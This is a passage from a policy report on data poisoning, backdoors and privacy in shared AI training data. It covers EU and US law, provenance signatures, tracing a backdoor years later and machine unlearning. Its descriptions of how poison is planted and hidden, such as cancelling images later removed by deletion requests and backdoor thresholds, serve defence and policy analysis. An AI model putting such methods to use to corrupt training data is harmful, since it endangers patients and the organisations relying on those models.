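*When More is Less* (2023) identifies one way extra data does harm. Suppose 30 per cent of the scans from one hospital show pneumonia, but only 2 per cent from another do. A model trained on both can reduce its average error by recognising images from the second hospital's scanner and predicting "healthy" more often for them. It will then miss some of the pneumonia cases there. The scanner's distinctive look works much like a backdoor's trigger, although nobody planted it. In the study, the harm was usually greater when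 the disease was rarer in the added data, and it varied a lot between diseases.

A hospital can protect itself by testing the joint model on its own patients' records and keeping its local model if the local one does better. This would catch unsuitable data and crude poisoning, but not a backdoor whose trigger is missing from those records.

### Why the schemes chose differently

| Scheme | Who contributes | Does an attacker profit? | Harm from one error | Main design choice |
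|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone keyboards (live) | Millions of unnamed phones | Hardly | A bad suggestion | Limit each phone's influence and hide its data |
| Banks (mostly simulated) | Known banks, with data that customers create | Yes | A missed criminal or a blocked customer | Pool protected transactions, or share only warnings |
| Malware (live) | Anyone | Yes | An infected network | Keep files readable and have many engines check them |
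| Hospitals (research on real records) | Known institutions | Hardly | Wrong treatment | Keep records in place and control their use |

Google can train on people's typing without inspecting it because a bad suggestion does almost no harm and hardly anyone profits from it. It also has so many phones that it can severely limit each one's influence and still train a useful model. A group of four cancer centres can't limit influence that way, because each centre supplies a large part of what the model learns. The centres can rely on contracts and audits instead, since they know one another and none of them makes money from a wrong diagnosis.

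Security firms can't rely on their contributors' identity or goodwill, so they have to inspect the files, and submitters lose privacy as a result. That loss is easier to accept when the file is a program than when it is a bank statement. Banks have the hardest case because criminals profit from poisoning their data, which also describes the private lives of millions of honest customers. Vetting the member banks doesn't solve this, since an honest bank will still pass on the records its dishonest customers create.

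## What do law and official guidance require?

Security agencies advise banks and hospitals to keep detailed records of where data came from and who changed it, but privacy law requires them to collect little data and delete it when they no longer need it. The European Union deals with security and privacy mostly in separate laws. The United States has a law on sharing threat data that covers both, but it expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

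### Signatures and permanent records

The NSA and its partners wrote their May 2025 guidance mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. It is not legally binding. Much of it concerns provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and who has changed it.

Hashes don't help if an intruder can replace both a file and its hash, so the agencies also recommend digital signatures. The owner of a dataset signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the secret key can't sign an altered version. Anyone who revises the data should sign the revision, and every change should go into an append-only ledger, a log from which nobody can remove entries. If the database fails its certificate check before training, the developer should abort the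 run and audit the whole database.

These measures show who supplied the data, but not whether it is true, since a poisoner can validly sign a poisoned record. Pages crawled from the web usually lack even this protection, because there is no trusted curator to sign them and no original version to compare them with. The NSA and its partners consider it impractical for now to prescribe exact methods for filtering web-scale data, and call the work "a best-effort endeavor". They suggest that buyers ask suppliers to certify that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data, but such a certification wouldn't rule out a backdoor that nobody has found.

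To protect privacy, the agencies recommend differential privacy, federated learning and masking, which replaces sensitive values with realistic invented ones. They warn that some of these methods take a lot of computing power and that differential privacy can reduce accuracy. They also recommend combining federated learning with cryptography that hides each party's data, but don't mention that hiding the data makes poisoned updates harder to spot.

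### Data quality and attacks under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some of this compulsory, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in medical devices. Article 10 requires their developers to have suitable practices for managing "data collection processes and the origin of data" (quoted in DATUREX's *Art. 10 AI Act*). For personal data, they must also consider why it was originally collected. The data must be representative enough for the system's purpose and, as far as possible, free of errors.

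According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the EU AI Act requires developers to take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to poison training data or pretrained components. The article also covers adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The act's explanatory notes, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, list both data poisoning and membership inference as examples of cyberattacks. A developer therefore can't satisfy the article by preventing poisoning in a way that leaves the training data exposed.

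Neither article specifies how many poisoned records a system must withstand. It may also be unclear which rule applies to a false record. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both attacks and accidents. Article 15, however, treats attacks under cybersecurity and ordinary errors under robustness. A developer who finds a wrong label often can't tell whether somebody planted it. Article 15 also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that fits a hacker better than a member hospital that submits false records.

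These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

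Language models trained on the open web mostly come under other articles. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models but doesn't mention data poisoning.

### What the GDPR limits and protects

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies whenever an organisation uses personal data, including to train AI. Its data minimisation rule limits the organisation to the data it needs for a stated purpose. Its storage limitation rule lets the organisation keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased in certain cases, for example when the organisation no longer needs the data, or when they withdraw consent and the organisation has no other legal ground for keeping it.

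These rules make it hard to justify collecting personal data just to dilute poisoned data. A hospital that wanted a million extra patient records for this purpose would have to show that it needed them, and the experiments suggest they would do little against a backdoor. It would have a better case for collecting records of a rare illness that its model handles badly.

The GDPR also supports some defences against data poisoning. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and protect it from tampering. Its definition of a data breach covers unlawful alteration as well as disclosure, so an intruder who changes patients' diagnoses in a training database causes a breach even if no information leaks.

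Deleting a record from the database may not be enough if the model still reveals it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Regulators have to judge how easily someone could extract the data. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order the developer to delete the dataset or even the model itself.

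### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on data and AI. The AI part became law in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules and widened an exception for sensitive data, such as information on health or ethnicity. Developers of high-risk systems could already use such data to find and correct bias, and now other developers and organisations that use AI can too. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, won't work. They can't pass the sensitive data to anyone else, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The exception therefore lets a hospital check whether its model covers all patients, but doesn't let it pool the data for that check with other hospitals or use the data to trace poisoned data.

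The GDPR part is still a proposal. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026. Talks can't start until the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

One proposed article would confirm that developers can rely on their "legitimate interests", rather than people's consent, to train and run AI. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes another that would allow some sensitive data that ends up in training sets. The Council kept this exception but added safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

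In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb calls the GDPR change a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. Critics quoted in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* object that it would cover old chats and posts by people who have never been an AI company's customers, and that the promised safeguards mostly repeat existing duties. Europe's data protection authorities took a milder view in February 2026, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. They saw no need for the provision on legitimate interests, but asked for more transparency and a clear right to object if it stays.

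The proposal would matter for poisoning mainly because it would make personal data easier to collect. A clearer legal basis for training on web posts would not help developers check who wrote them or whether they are true.

### Tracing a backdoor years later

Suppose ten hospitals pool scans in 2028 to train a diagnostic model, then delete the scans when training ends. In 2031 a doctor notices that the model labels any scan with a small mark in one corner as healthy. Investigators want to find the training scans with that mark, learn who sent them, and check what else the same source contributed. How much of this they can do depends on which records remain.

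| What the pool kept | What investigators can do | Privacy risk from the stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Scans, hospital names and patient codes | Search all scans for the mark and trace them | A leak exposes the scans, and someone may recognise a patient |
| Hashes of scans and hospital names | Check whether a suspect scan was used and who sent it | Anyone with a copy of a scan can check whether it was used |
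| Hospital names and numbers of scans | See how much each hospital supplied | Very little |
| Nothing | Replace the model or retrain it on new scans | None |

Nobody can search hashes of the scans for a mark, because a hash doesn't show what the scan looks like. Hashes also protect short records poorly. If the pool hashed ten-digit patient numbers, an attacker could try all ten billion possible numbers on a graphics processor in seconds. Mixing a secret key into each hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

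The GDPR does not require the hospitals to delete the scans in 2028. They could name security as one of their purposes and keep the scans while the model is in use, if they set a time limit and can show that they need the scans. Under the law's introduction, network and information security counts as a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Health data needs a further legal ground, which might be explicit consent or scientific research. Keeping everything indefinitely in case it proves useful would be much harder to defend.

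If a patient asks for erasure in 2029, the pool can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim, a legal obligation or public health, or if deletion would seriously impair research. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years, including a description of where the training data came from. That obligation would justify keeping the description, but probably not the scans. The exception for legal claims matters if the contributor is a person, because a poisoner could otherwise use the right to erasure to destroy the evidence.

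Recording who contributed data raises fewer legal problems when the contributors are organisations. The GDPR protects people, so the pool can record that a batch came from a particular hospital and keep that record permanently. The name of the employee who uploaded the batch is personal data, as is the identity of a phone's owner or a web page's author.

The hospitals can also replace patients' names with codes and keep the key themselves. The EU's top court has ruled that coded records may be personal data for an organisation with the key but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable way to identify anyone. The Council wants to write this into a new Article 25a, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The pool might then be free to keep the coded scans, and the hospitals could identify the patients if an investigation required it. But if the pool could demand the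 key, it could identify people, and the GDPR would probably apply to it again. AI agents that can re-identify people from indirect clues may also reduce the number of coded datasets that fall outside the GDPR.

### Does deleting a record's influence remove the poison?

Once investigators have found the poisoned records, the developer has to remove their effect from the model. Machine unlearning, a set of methods for removing a record's influence from a trained model, seems to offer one remedy for both poisoning and privacy problems, since developers could use it on poisoned records and on the records of patients who want to be forgotten.

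The surest way to remove records from a model is to retrain it without them. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation this takes in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) by splitting the data among many models, as Levine and Feizi did to limit the effect of poisoned data. Deleting a record then means retraining only the model that was trained on it, but splitting the data lowers accuracy in both methods.

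Other methods adjust the finished model instead. Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several of these methods on image classifiers and language models in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), and found that they failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poison, even with a fairly large computing budget. One likely reason is that attackers design poison to have a large effect on a model, whereas an ordinary patient's record barely changes it, so a small adjustment may be enough to hide the record.

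A developer may also find only some of the poison. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) that most unlearning methods, including full retraining, worked only if the developer had identified most of the manipulated records. One method had limited success with only a small portion of them. If an attacker planted 1,000 documents and the developer found 700, the remaining 300 would still be more than the 250 that were enough for a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

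Deleting data can trigger an attack. In *Hidden Poison* (2022), Jimmy Di and colleagues added poisoned images to a training set, along with other images that cancelled out their effect, so the model behaved normally. The attacker then asked the developer to delete the second group. After retraining without those images, the model misclassified the attacker's target. A developer who honours deletion requests therefore needs to test the retrained model as carefully as the original.

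### An American law on sharing threat data

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 tries to protect privacy without discouraging companies from warning one another. It lets companies share threat warnings, which it calls "cyber threat indicators", with each other and with the government, and it protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits over the sharing. According to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), the Act also exempts these companies from antitrust law and overrides conflicting state laws.

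In return, a company must check each indicator before sharing it, manually or with software, and remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. Suppose a hospital receives a phishing email that mentions a patient's name and diagnosis. The hospital can share the sender's address and the malicious link, but must remove the name and diagnosis. If the attacker sent the email from a nurse's hacked account, the nurse's address can stay because it helps others recognise the attack.

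The duty limits exposure but does little to keep out false warnings. Federal agencies must have a way to tell recipients when an indicator turns out to be wrong, but companies don't have to prove an indicator is accurate before sharing it. The government's automated exchange withholds the submitter's identity from other members by default. This encourages companies to report attacks but makes it harder for recipients to judge how far to trust a warning.

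Evidence that the law increases sharing is mixed. Wiley Rein, a law firm that advises companies on such matters, credits it with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that broke into American telephone networks. Investigators passed information to 80 other countries, though they might have done much of this without the law. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the automated exchange fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, partly because a major federal contributor stopped taking part. Legal protection was in place throughout, so it was evidently not enough to maintain sharing through that exchange.

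The law lapsed for about six weeks, starting in October 2025 during a government shutdown. The lapse seems to have had a limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. A permanent end to the law could have a larger effect, because this lapse was short and companies may have expected Congress to restore the protections, as it later did retroactively.

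Congress has since relied on short extensions, and the law lapsed briefly again early in 2026. The House of Representatives passed a version of the annual defence bill that would extend the law through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. At the end of November, lawmakers had not agreed on how to fund the government after 11 December, though another temporary measure looked inevitable, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. That measure could extend the law again.

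Industry groups want the ten-year extension because AI lets attackers find and exploit software flaws faster. They also warn that a lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse that companies and agencies use to find and fix such flaws, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a long-term renewal over free-speech concerns.

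Privacy groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, opposed the law in 2015. They argued that companies would share too much personal information, because the law requires companies to remove only what they know to be personal and unrelated to the threat. They also objected that the law lets the government use the data to investigate some crimes unrelated to hacking.

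Some supporters of sharing also want changes. In Computer Weekly's *US cyber intel sharing law set for temporary extension*, Jiwon Ma of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, called for clearer standards on handling data and for more small and rural operators to take part. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the software company Exabeam, said the legal protections had worked but that federal agencies had used "cyber security coordination" to expand their role. He would keep the protections and let private companies run more of the sharing.
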